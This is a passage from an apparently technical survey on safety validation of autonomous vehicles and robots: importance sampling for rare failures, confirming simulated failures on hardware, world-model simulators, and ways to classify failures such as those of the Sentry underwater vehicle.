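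0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 3.2 in 100,000.

Getting the error down to 10% takes at least 19,000 rollouts, far more than 450, but the tester doesn't have to guess where the failures are. Splitting needs a robustness value, not just a pass or fail. It can also miss a failure region if no rollouts leading towards it survive an early round.

### Choosing each disturbance from the current state

Real rollouts contain many disturbances. One test of the F-16 ground-avoidance software had six sensor errors at each of 200 steps, and it is very hard to fit a single distribution to all 1,200. State-dependent sampling instead chooses each disturbance according to the situation at that step. The weight of the whole rollout is the product of the weights at each step, so small mismatches compound. If the weight at each step varies independently by 10% around 1, the average squared weight after 200 steps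 is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7. If it varies by 30%, the average is about 30 million, which makes the estimate useless.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derived the ideal rule. Let *v*(*s*) be the probability of eventually failing from state *s*. The tester should draw each disturbance *x* with probability

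*q*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′) / *v*(*s*),

where *s*′ is the state that *x* leads to. Suppose the chance of a collision is currently 1 in 1,000. Another car has a 1% chance of braking hard, which would raise the chance of a collision to 5%. Under the rule, the other car brakes hard in 0.01 × 0.05 / 0.001, or 50%, of rollouts. If *v* were exact, every rollout would end in a failure, and each failure would appear in its correct proportion. But *v* at the starting state is the very probability the tester wants to know.

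In a simulation of a car turning left onto a two-lane road, the researchers approximated *v* by working backwards from collisions. Each car had 900 possible states. A computer can handle the 810,000 combinations for two cars, but five cars had about 6 × 10¹⁴, so the researchers solved the problem for each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the answers. The share of rollouts ending in a collision rose from 0.8% to 16.7% with two cars, and from 0.11% to 22.2% with five. The cross-entropy method reached only 0.9% and 0.27%.

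Corso and colleagues kept the five-car problem manageable by letting only one of the other cars deviate from normal driving at each step. This restriction excludes collisions that require two cars to deviate at the same step. They also counted failures but left estimating the probability of failure to later work.

Delecki and colleagues did estimate it, in the study that introduced the smoothed failure boundary. They trained a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a bell curve for the next disturbance. They compared it with three other methods on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 rollouts each. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in per cent, and their spread across trials:

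| System | Failures per 100,000 | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 1.96 | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −41 ± 28 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.90 | 15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −26 ± 55 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 | 30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −91 ± 10 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.59 | 39 ± 88 | 63 ± 175 | −91 ± 45 | 6 ± 10 |

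The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value and agreed closely with one another, just as in the example with failures on both sides. A tester who judged the methods only by the spread of their estimates would have trusted the cross-entropy method more than plain sampling. The reinforcement learning method had a larger error on the aircraft system, where its estimates were consistently about a tenth of the true value.

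The state-dependent bell curve did best on all four. Its remaining errors are too small to interpret because the "true" values are themselves estimates from 10 million plain rollouts. For the pendulum, those rollouts contain only about 196 failures, so the "true" value has an error of about 7%.

### Replacing rollouts with a statistical model

When each rollout is slow, even a few thousand may be too many. Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues used on the runway detector, uses the same kind of statistical model as Bayesian optimisation to predict whether untried disturbances would cause a failure. It works even if each test returns only pass or fail. In each round it selects three new tests:

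- **Exploration:** the point where the prediction is most uncertain.
- **Boundary refinement:** a point on the predicted border between passing and failing.
- **Failure sampling:** a random point from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to its probability in use.

The first two favour likely disturbances early on and gradually spread to the rest. At the end, the program checks the model's prediction at 250,000 grid points and adds up the probabilities of the points where the model predicts failure.

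The researchers tried leaving out some of these kinds of test on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With 90 tests in total, using all three kinds gave an average error of 3.6%. Exploration alone gave 4.4%, failure sampling alone 22% and boundary refinement alone 94%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from exploration. Without it, the method can keep testing along the edge of one region and never find the other.

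For the runway detector, 571 of 999 simulated images caused a failure. Correcting for how the tests were chosen gave an estimated failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000. The estimate settled after just over 400 images. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images, giving a relative error of roughly 40%, and would have needed about 17,000 images to reduce the error to 10%.

Nobody knows how often the runway detector really fails, so the estimate cannot be checked directly. It relies on the model's predictions and would miss a small region of failures between the tested points. The test also varied only two variables. An equally fine grid over six variables would have about 10¹⁶ points, and the researchers recommend adaptive sampling for such cases.

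### Training traffic to test a car

The best-known use of importance sampling on self-driving cars is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The simulated traffic around the car mostly behaves as it does in recorded driving data. At informative moments, a trained neural network makes a selected vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, and the importance weights correct for this afterwards. An earlier study, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), had found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise normal traffic could greatly reduce the test miles needed.

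Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because almost all the training data showed uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments when no crash is close and joins up the rest. In one experiment, it removed 80.5% of rollouts completely and 99.3% of all time steps.

The reward penalised crashes that had large weights, so the network learned to make the estimate precise rather than just cause as many crashes as possible. This worked only when a separate, fixed policy collected the training data. When the network learned from traffic it controlled itself, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

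In the main simulation, a car drove 400 m on a two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests in ordinary traffic, and about 3.2 times per 1,000 tests with the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, the researchers reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. These figures compare numbers of tests, so they leave out the computation needed to train the traffic.

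The researchers also checked that the weighted results matched ordinary traffic for different types and severities of crash. The comparison used 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, which at that crash rate contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to confirm the overall rate to within about 16%, but too few to check the rates of uncommon types reliably.

They then used the open-source software Autoware to drive a real car on a 4 km highway track and an urban test track. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so the car could collide with it safely.

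Traffic that exposes one car's weaknesses may not expose another's. Feng and colleagues tested a second simulated car without retraining the traffic and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster, but this is only one example. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects cases from a very large collection of recorded driving, so that the set resembles ordinary driving but also includes high-risk situations. The 2023 study's method is less dated than its starting point, which was that self-driving cars were substantially less safe than human drivers. That is no longer true of Waymo's injury record.

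### What an estimate depends on

A relative error of 10% includes only the chance variation from sampling. It doesn't include errors in the disturbance model, which can matter much more even when they are small. In the example with failures above 4, if the standard deviation of the disturbance is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is about 14 in 100,000, more than four times the estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the probability is about a seventh of the estimate.

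Measuring the disturbance more carefully improves the estimate of the failure probability, but slowly. Finding the standard deviation to within 1% takes about 5,000 independent measurements, and a 1% error still changes the estimated failure probability by about 17%. The estimate also assumes that the bell curve remains accurate beyond four standard deviations, where 5,000 measurements would probably include no examples.

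For their runway estimate, Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles vary around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. They say the estimate depends largely on such choices, and suggest learning these figures from flight data to make it more realistic.

Testers can at least check how sensitive an estimate is to the disturbance model without running the simulator again. A new model changes *p*(*x*) but not the rollouts, so testers only need to recalculate the weights. In the example, the same 450 rollouts give an estimate for a standard deviation of 1.1 with an error of about 9%. This works if the original draws cover the disturbances that matter under the new model. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recommends a similar sensitivity analysis for accident rates, to show which quantities engineers most need to measure and which are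 hard to measure because they concern very rare events.

Another approach is to use a deliberately pessimistic disturbance model. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for commercial self-driving truck software in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They assumed an upper limit for the error in the other vehicle's perceived position instead of measuring a real sensor. The standard deviation of this error along the road was 1 m plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

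That argument is weaker for errors that persist, because the model draws a new error at each step. On a real truck, errors could stay in the same direction for several seconds much more often than the model implies, even if they are no larger.

The truck had no collisions in 2,000 plain rollouts, which by the rule of three shows only that the collision rate under the disturbance model is below about 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 rollouts, and a diffusion model caused them in 3%. Neither percentage is a failure rate, and Warner and colleagues did not calculate a failure probability. The collisions from adaptive stress testing were so improbable under the disturbance model that they would add almost nothing to a weighted estimate.

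Errors in the simulator are harder to correct, because new weights can't change what happened in a rollout. Suppose the simulated brakes are slightly better than the real ones, so that the real robot fails when *x* is above 3.5 instead of 4. The true failure probability is then 23 in 100,000, about seven times the estimate. More rollouts in the same simulator would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error, so the tester has to compare some rollouts with the real machine's behaviour.

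## Confirming simulated failures on the real robot

To confirm a simulated failure, the tester has to run the scenario on the real robot. These trials are slow, expensive and sometimes destructive, so testers with a small hardware budget use the simulator as a cheaper proxy for the robot to choose which few trials to run.

### False failures and missed failures

A simulator can produce a false failure, which does not happen on the real robot, or miss a failure, so that the robot passes a scenario in simulation but fails it on hardware. False failures waste engineers' time, but running the scenario on hardware reveals them. Missed failures are harder to notice because testers usually repeat only the simulated failures on hardware.

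Suppose a robot fails 20 of 1,000 scenarios in simulation, and the real robot also fails 12 of those 20. If hardware results are repeatable, 20 real trials are enough to identify all 8 false failures. Now suppose the real robot would also fail 10 of the 980 scenarios it passed in simulation. A tester picking from those 980 at random would need about 90 real trials, on average, to find the first of these missed failures.

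### Track tests of a self-driving car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early measurement of how often simulated failures recur on a real car. The study used a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and a simulator containing a digital copy of a test track in California. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated partway, and walked on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre.

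About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke this rule. The researchers took seven cases to the track, where a motorised dummy played the pedestrian, and ran each several times:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

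Both failing cases recurred on the track, one in two of its four runs and the other in three. The combined rate of five failures in eight runs (62.5%) reflects variation between runs, and doesn't mean that 37.5% of the simulated failures were false. If a real failure recurs in 62.5% of runs, a tester who tries it once has a 37.5% chance of wrongly dismissing it. Three independent tries reduce that chance to about 5%.

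In the single missed failure, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. It kept well clear in the other two runs of the same case. Fourteen of the 15 runs were safe, but 15 runs are far too few to rule out that the car would break the rule on the track in 2% of the nearly 1,270 cases it passed in simulation. That rate would mean about 25 missed failures, almost as many failures as the simulated search found.

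More runs would have taken a lot of labour, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. The researchers also left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off after a long delay, because they were hard to reproduce with the track equipment.

Some of the mismatch came from that equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues measured the timings in four track runs and used them to simulate those runs again. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The simulated lidar, a laser distance sensor, also returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on a different computer. The researchers concluded that the simulator could find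 useful tests but was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. Later checks on robot arms, including the real-arm test of Q-DEG, have also used few trials.

### Correcting an average with a proxy

An inaccurate simulator can still make hardware trials more informative. Suppose engineers want to know how far a robot arm misses its target on average. In 50 hardware trials, the average miss is 4.0 cm. In simulation, the average is 3.0 cm for the same 50 scenarios and 3.5 cm for 5,000 others. The 50 scenarios were probably easier than usual, so 4.0 cm is probably too low. The method of control variates adds back part of the difference:

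4.0 + *β* × (3.5 − 3.0) = 4.4 cm, with *β* = 0.8.

The weight *β* depends on how closely the simulated and real results rise and fall together. The simulated misses are about 1 cm too small, but this constant error cancels in the subtraction.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, if *β* has its best value, as

(*V* / *n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*n* + *k*)).

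Here *V* is the variance of a single hardware result, *n* is the number of scenarios run on both systems, and *k* is the number run only on the proxy. The correlation *ρ* is 1 or −1 if the proxy's results predict the real ones perfectly along a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited proxy runs, the variance of the estimate is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of what it would be with hardware alone, so 36 hardware trials combined with the proxy are as informative as 100 without it. If *k* is only equal to *n*, 68% of the variance remains. With a correlation of 0.3, 91% remains even with unlimited proxy runs.

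Luo and colleagues tried this on recordings from a real self-driving car, using a simulator that rebuilds scenes from the recordings. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation between simulated and real values was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated scenes to 138 real ones cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, and they calculated that matching this precision with real scenes alone would take 807 of them. For a real four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations cut the variance by 0.3%. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used a quarter of the 200 hardware trials, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

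The correlation between simulated and real results depends on the scenarios chosen as well as the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used a related method to test policies on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For π0, a vision-language-action model, the correlation was 0.59 when objects started in any of four positions, and the simulations saved over 20% of the hardware trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations saved none. The robot and simulator were the same, but π0's success rate now varied less, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained.

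Badithela and colleagues also warn that the control-variate method can give confidence intervals that are too narrow, because it estimates its variance from the paired trials and that estimate may be too low when there are few trials. Their method avoids this problem, but its intervals are somewhat wider in some cases.

Neither method is designed to find rare failures. A small random set of hardware trials will usually contain no failures. The hardware results are then all the same, so they have no correlation with the simulated results to use, and the estimated failure rate is zero whatever happened in simulation. To find failures with few hardware trials, the tester has to choose the trials instead of drawing them at random.

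### Testing where the simulator predicts success

One approach is to use the limited hardware trials to look for failures that simulation missed. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) first used extensive simulation to map the scenarios in which they expected the robot to fail. They then ran hardware trials only in the remaining scenarios, starting with ones that would take the robot through a wide range of states. After each trial, they updated a statistical model of the risk and chose the next trial from the region that the model still classified as safe, as far as possible from earlier trials.

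They tried this on two machines. A robot arm pushed a T-shaped block to a marked spot, with a budget of 20 trials, and a small racing car followed a curved path, with a budget of 30. They checked the predictions against 20 further random trials on each machine:

| Real outcomes predicted correctly | Simulation alone | Simulation and hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: failures | 11% | 89% |
| Arm: successes | 91% | 82% |
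| Car: failures | 36% | 100% |
| Car: successes | 100% | 100% |

The simulations had missed most of the failures because their models were incomplete. The arm's simulator modelled only the block and the tip that pushed it, so it ignored the limits of the arm's reach. The car's simulator left out sideways tyre slip, and this slip made the real car fail at much lower speeds than predicted.

The arm's percentages match nine failures and eleven successes in the 20 check trials. On those counts, the hardware trials let the model predict eight of the nine failures instead of one, with one extra false alarm. This is a large improvement, but nearly half of the random trials failed, so the study doesn't show that 20 or 30 trials would be enough to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 scenarios.

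A numerical risk score also doesn't explain why a robot failed. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added feedback from an expert, either a person or a language model. Their method uses the feedback to build a statistical model of the failures and to choose varied new tests. On the same block-pushing task, they found failures caused by the arm's joint limits and others caused by gaps in the policy's training data. In response to one failure, they improved the policy by supplying better demonstrations. They also found that an object detector for self-driving cars failed in poor light and at long distances, although they ran those tests in a simulator.

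### Choosing target tests with a corrected proxy

In August 2026, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combined control variates with a search for varied failures. Their method works in rounds:

1. Run a few random scenarios on the target, and train a neural network to predict the target's result from a description of the scenario.
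2. Score the untested scenarios by how unexplored they are, and keep the highest.
3. Estimate the risk of each one, and keep those above the failure threshold.
4. Divide these into as many clusters as there are tests in the batch, and run the scenario closest to the centre of each cluster on the target.
5. Retrain the network on all the target results, and return to step 2.

The risk estimate comes from a neighbourhood of similar scenarios. Suppose the failure threshold is 0.7, and the network predicts an average risk of 0.66 for ten scenarios near the candidate. The proxy's average is 0.40 for the same ten and 0.50 for a larger sample from the neighbourhood. With a *β* of 0.5, the corrected risk is 0.66 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.71, which is above the threshold, so the candidate is kept.

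The 0.66 is a prediction, though, not a hardware measurement. The correction reduces the error from looking at only ten neighbours, but it doesn't remove any systematic error in the network's predictions, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge. Removing that error requires new target tests.

The **exploration score** is based on clusters of the scenarios already tested. For each candidate, it is the mutual information between two uncertain quantities: which cluster the candidate belongs to, if any, and whether testing it would reveal new territory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity would reduce uncertainty about the other. The score is low for a candidate in the middle of a tested cluster and higher for one between or outside the clusters. According to the formulas, it falls again for an extremely remote candidate, because there is little doubt that it is new, so the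 score favours the edges of the explored region.

**The batch selection** prevents the method from spending a whole round on near-copies of one failure.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks, but only one of the targets was a working robot:

| Task | Proxy | Target | Was the target real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | Playback of recorded driving | Simulation that responds to the car's actions | No |
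| Picking up a drink can (SIMPLER) | Photorealistic simulator | Similar simulator with extra visual noise | No |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI) | Computer-generated copies of road scenes | Recorded camera images of real roads | Real images, but no car in operation |
| Following speed commands (Quadruped) | Simulated four-legged robot | Unitree Go2 robot | Yes |

On the driving task, 32% of the method's tests found a failure, compared with 21% to 23% for random sampling at the severity levels tried. BAMS, an earlier method that also combines low- and high-fidelity tests, reached 27%. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha et al., 2024) had reported that BAMS found ten times as many issues as random sampling on real driving data. Parashar and colleagues attribute its weaker result here to its Gaussian process, which works poorly with 170 tests of scenarios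 described by 384 numbers.

The proxy contributed little to the driving result. When the researchers removed it, the share of tests that found a failure rose from 32% to 35%, and the failures became a little less varied. In the regions where failures occurred, the correlation between the proxy and the network's predictions was only about 0.15.

It was about 0.5 on the vehicle-detection task, where the proxy clearly helped. With the proxy, 24% of tests found a failure of at least moderate severity, compared with 14% when the same number of extra network predictions replaced it. Removing the exploration score raised the share to 30%, but the failures were less spread out, and the coverage score fell from 0.78 to 0.60. A tester who only wants a high failure count would do better without exploration.

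On the can-picking task, the method found that visual clutter caused most of the failures. The failures fell into two main groups, one with the camera shifted to the left and the other with it shifted to the right. The method also found missed failures, in which the robot grasped the can in the proxy simulator but not in the target.

The quadruped experiment is the most relevant to real hardware, but it was small. The researchers did two runs of 30 tests each, and the method chose 20 of the tests in each run. At the failure threshold, 60% of the tests produced a failure, compared with 50% for BAMS, a difference of two or three tests per run. The method also found severe failures in about 20% of its tests, while BAMS found none.

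These may not have been failures of the robot. It walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and at high commanded speeds it came close to a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The specification counted the resulting speed error as a failure, although stopping in front of an obstacle is the correct behaviour. The real robot also ran the manufacturer's controller, while the simulated one ran a learned policy. Differences between the two therefore reflect their controllers as well as the simulator's accuracy.

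### Generative simulators

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's sensors will record next, given the robot's actions. Testers can use the model as a simulator by feeding each prediction back into it.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The Waymo model generates camera images together with lidar data. Engineers can control the car's driving and the layout of the scene, including traffic lights and other road users. They can also use written prompts to control the weather, the time of day or the entire scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. A more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as a car negotiating a narrow lane.

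Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac, a hazard related to one of its recalls. Waymo has few or no recordings of such events, so it relies on what Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos.

This kind of model also helps with ordinary scenes. Simulators that rebuild a scene from recordings fail when the simulated car leaves the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. A search for failures often sends the car off that route. The world model can generate the missing view. However, even if its picture of an elephant looks convincing, the matching lidar data may be wrong, and the elephant may not move as a real one would.

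Waymo calls the results highly realistic, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures. It doesn't compare generated rollouts with real drives or report how many failures found in the model recurred on a track or road.

Studies of world models for robot arms suggest that this comparison matters, because the models' errors tend to hide failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models by running the same policies in each model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. It checked whether the policies failed for the same reasons, at the same stage of the task, and under the same conditions. The test of conditions used pairs of similar simulated scenes in which a policy succeeded less often in one than in the other, for example because a basket had moved. In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses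 understated the drop. If the real success rate fell from 90% to 20%, a model might show a fall to only 70%, and the tester would conclude that moving the basket hardly mattered.

A world model can also predict how often a policy succeeds without correctly predicting where it fails. All seven models were poor at showing which policies failed at which stage, including the one that best tracked overall success. An engineer relying on that model might know how often a robot fails but try to repair the wrong part of its behaviour.

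Other studies found the same optimistic bias. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies did better in both of the world models tested than on a real robot, although each policy had only five real rollouts per task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a robot completing a grasp that had failed in the reference simulator. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its model's errors occurred mainly when the robot interacted with objects. These results show that realistic images are weak evidence of a model's accuracy, but they don't show that Waymo's model has the same bias, because driving involves much less contact.

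Waymo could provide stronger evidence by recreating its own past collisions and near misses. For the tow-truck collisions, it could generate the scene from just before the first contact and run the software version the car was using. The car should mispredict the pickup's path and hit it. If Waymo then straightened the pickup behind the tow truck, the collision should disappear. The world model would need to be trained without recordings of these events, since it might otherwise reproduce them.

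Waymo would have to stage some of the generated scenes on a closed track to test hazards it has never recorded. These should include a random sample of scenes that the car passed in simulation, because testing only the simulated failures would again not reveal the ones that the simulation missed. If 100 such passed scenes produced no failure on the track, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of missed failures, for the kinds of scene that a track can reproduce.

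## Classifying failures and tracing their causes

Searches and hardware trials can leave engineers with hundreds of confirmed failures, too many to investigate one by one. They sort the failures into groups so they can count each kind, assign it to the right team and choose a response. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) gives similar reasons for collecting failure data: it supports automatic fault detection and recovery, gives manufacturers feedback on their designs, and lets project managers draw up accurate schedules.

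A single way of grouping failures rarely serves every purpose. The label "wheel motor" is enough to assign a failure to a team, but not to decide whether the robot should stop, retry or carry on slowly. Grouping by severity helps more with that decision, but it puts a burnt-out motor in the same group as a crashed program.

### Published schemes

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, examined breakdowns of ground robots in search and rescue and military work, using 10 studies and 15 robot models. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, set out a classification using 44 examples. It separates physical failures, which happen within the robot, from human ones. Human failures are either slips, in which the operator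 carries out the right intention wrongly, or mistakes, in which the intention is wrong. Slips were more common than mistakes. Most physical failures came from the control system or the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings.

Carlson also recorded whether a crew could repair the robot in the field, and whether the robot had to stop working until it was repaired. These records are useful for deciding which spare parts to carry, but they don't show what caused the failure.

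Other schemes group failures according to the machine's design. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, a review of 150 studies, divides a vehicle into six subsystems (propulsion, navigation, communication, power, environmental detection and emergency) and lists the main failure modes and possible causes for each. A designer can work through such a list much like an FMEA. A failure that starts in the power supply and shows up as a navigation error is harder to classify.

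In *Beyond Robustness*, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) classify approaches to making teams of robots resilient, rather than the failures themselves. They argue that engineers usually achieve robustness by adding spare capacity and by assuming, often unrealistically, that they know the uncertainties and adversaries in advance. Their scheme helps engineers choose a response only after they have identified the problem.

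Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, try to connect the two by recording three things about each failure:

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Cause | Software, hardware, environmental disruption or human error |
| Condition | Whether the failure is constant or intermittent, which state of the robot goes with it, when that state occurs, and whether it really causes the failure |
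| Effect | Abortive (the mission can't continue), deviative (an action doesn't have the expected result, such as a vehicle drifting off its path) or degradative (no noticeable effect yet, but one may follow, such as a battery running low near the end of the mission) |

The robot itself is meant to use these records. If switching on a certain power channel always overloads the electrical system, planning software can leave that channel off and report to the operators why it rejected a task that needs the channel.

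Any scheme can miss kinds of failure that its designers never considered. *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn* sorted 10,072 Amazon reviews of small household robots by the failures that customers described. The reviews revealed types and sources of failure that earlier work had overlooked, and the resulting scheme has twelve types in three categories: technical, interaction and service. (Honig and Oron-Gilad also have a separate scheme for interaction failures.) A service failure would probably never appear in a robot's logs. A tester who must use a fixed list should therefore include an "other" category and look for patterns in it once it starts to fill up.

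### The Sentry study

Thierauf and Scheutz based their scheme on reports from about 450 dives (some 5,400 hours) by Sentry, the US National Deep Submergence Facility's deep-diving underwater vehicle. UNOLS (2025), which coordinates US academic research ships, lists Thierauf as one of Sentry's software engineers. An earlier analysis, *Failure Rates and Failure Reduction Efforts* (2018), tabulated more than 400 Sentry dives from 2009 to 2016.

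The newer study used language models to categorise the dive reports. Two models agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and people settled the other 123. Random guesses among four equally likely categories would agree 25% of the time, so the models did much better than chance. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because both models could miscategorise a report in the same way, leaving no disagreement for people to settle.

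Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the dive plan as a failure event, even if the vehicle or its operators dealt with it. They give these outcomes for 445 dives:

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issue before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted partway through | 24 | 5.4% |

Failure rates for two robots can't be compared unless they use the same definition of failure. Over 5,400 hours, Sentry had a dive with at least one failure event about every 28 hours, but an aborted dive only about every 225 hours. Carlson found a similar problem with the ground robots, whose average time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours depending on the definition.

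Hardware was the most common of the study's four categories of cause and accounted for no more than half of the failures. The study doesn't give each category's share, but hardware's must be between 25% and 50%, so a monitor that checked only for hardware faults would miss at least half the failures. Software failures included duplicate processes that cut off sensor data from the navigation system. Environmental ones included bad weather and contact with the seabed. Human ones included planning errors and running out of time because the ship's schedule had changed. All of these causes made dives depart from the plan, but many are not defects in the vehicle.

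Most failures were intermittent, such as a program that crashed and restarted automatically. More than one in five were constant, and these generally coincided with aborted missions. Thierauf and Scheutz had more trouble with the other conditions, because a written report seldom shows whether a condition caused a failure or merely came before it.

### Classifying one failure

UNOLS's *Sentry Debrief Highlights* (2026), a short report from one cruise, shows how the scheme works and where it is hard to apply. Sentry carries a weight that helps it sink and should release it near the bottom. On this cruise, the weight failed to release four times, and Sentry hit the seafloor three times before the crew could force the weight to drop. One impact damaged the head of the strobe light, and the remaining seafloor photographs had half the expected illumination.

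There are at least two failures here, one leading to the other:

| | The weight doesn't release | The strobe loses half its light |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Probably hardware | Environmental (contact with the seabed) |
| Condition | Intermittent, at the end of the descent | Constant, after the impact |
| Effect | Deviative: the vehicle keeps sinking | Unclear |

The effect on the strobe is hard to classify. It wasn't abortive, because the mission could continue. It doesn't fit "degradative" either, because Thierauf and Scheutz reserve that term for problems that don't yet have a noticeable effect, and these photographs were already too dark. The scheme has no obvious place for a mission that runs to the end but returns poor data.

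Classifying the cause of the strobe's failure as "environmental" follows the study's own examples, but it would be a bad guide to repair. It would add one to the count of environmental causes, although the fault lay in the release of the weight, not in the seafloor. Engineers can avoid this by linking the two records and counting only the first failure in the chain when they set priorities for repair.

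Even "the weight doesn't release" is a symptom, since the mechanism might have jammed or the command might never have reached it. UNOLS also lists the problem in a root-cause analysis of an expedition on which Sentry failed to complete three of four deep dives. That analysis covered technical failures at depths of roughly 5,500 to 6,000 m, including water leaking into a thruster. Grouping these failures by condition would put them all under "deep water", even though a leaking thruster and a stuck weight need different repairs. Pressure could plausibly have caused both, but Sentry always drops this weight at the bottom of a descent, so it is hard to tell from dive reports whether depth or something else at that point prevented the release.

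The debriefs also record missions lost to "multibeam failure" on three other cruises. This label identifies the instrument that failed, a sonar that maps the seafloor, but not the cause, so the three entries could come from one recurring fault or three unrelated ones.

### Grouping failures with language models

Engineers can also derive the groups from the data. In an early example, *Detection of Unanticipated Faults for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Online Topic Models* (2018) used topic models to look for recurring patterns in sensor data from three deployments of an underwater vehicle. Topic models are statistical methods first developed to find themes in collections of text.

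Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, start from video and produce groups described in ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the camera frames from just before and after a failure. Starting at the moment of failure, work backwards and then forwards, and keep a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept.
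2. Show these frames to a vision-language model, and ask it to describe what happened and infer a plausible cause.
3. Give all the explanations to a language model, which sorts them into groups with names, short descriptions and keywords. Repeat this with several rewordings of the request, then have the model merge the results into one list.
4. Have the model assign each failure to the groups that fit it best, and set aside any failure that fits none.

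Because of the first step, a robot that stands still for twenty seconds contributes few frames, while a pot slipping from its gripper may contribute several. In tests on 100 simulated videos of kitchen tasks, 76% of the explanations produced this way matched an expert's, compared with 66% to 69% when the researchers took frames at fixed intervals.

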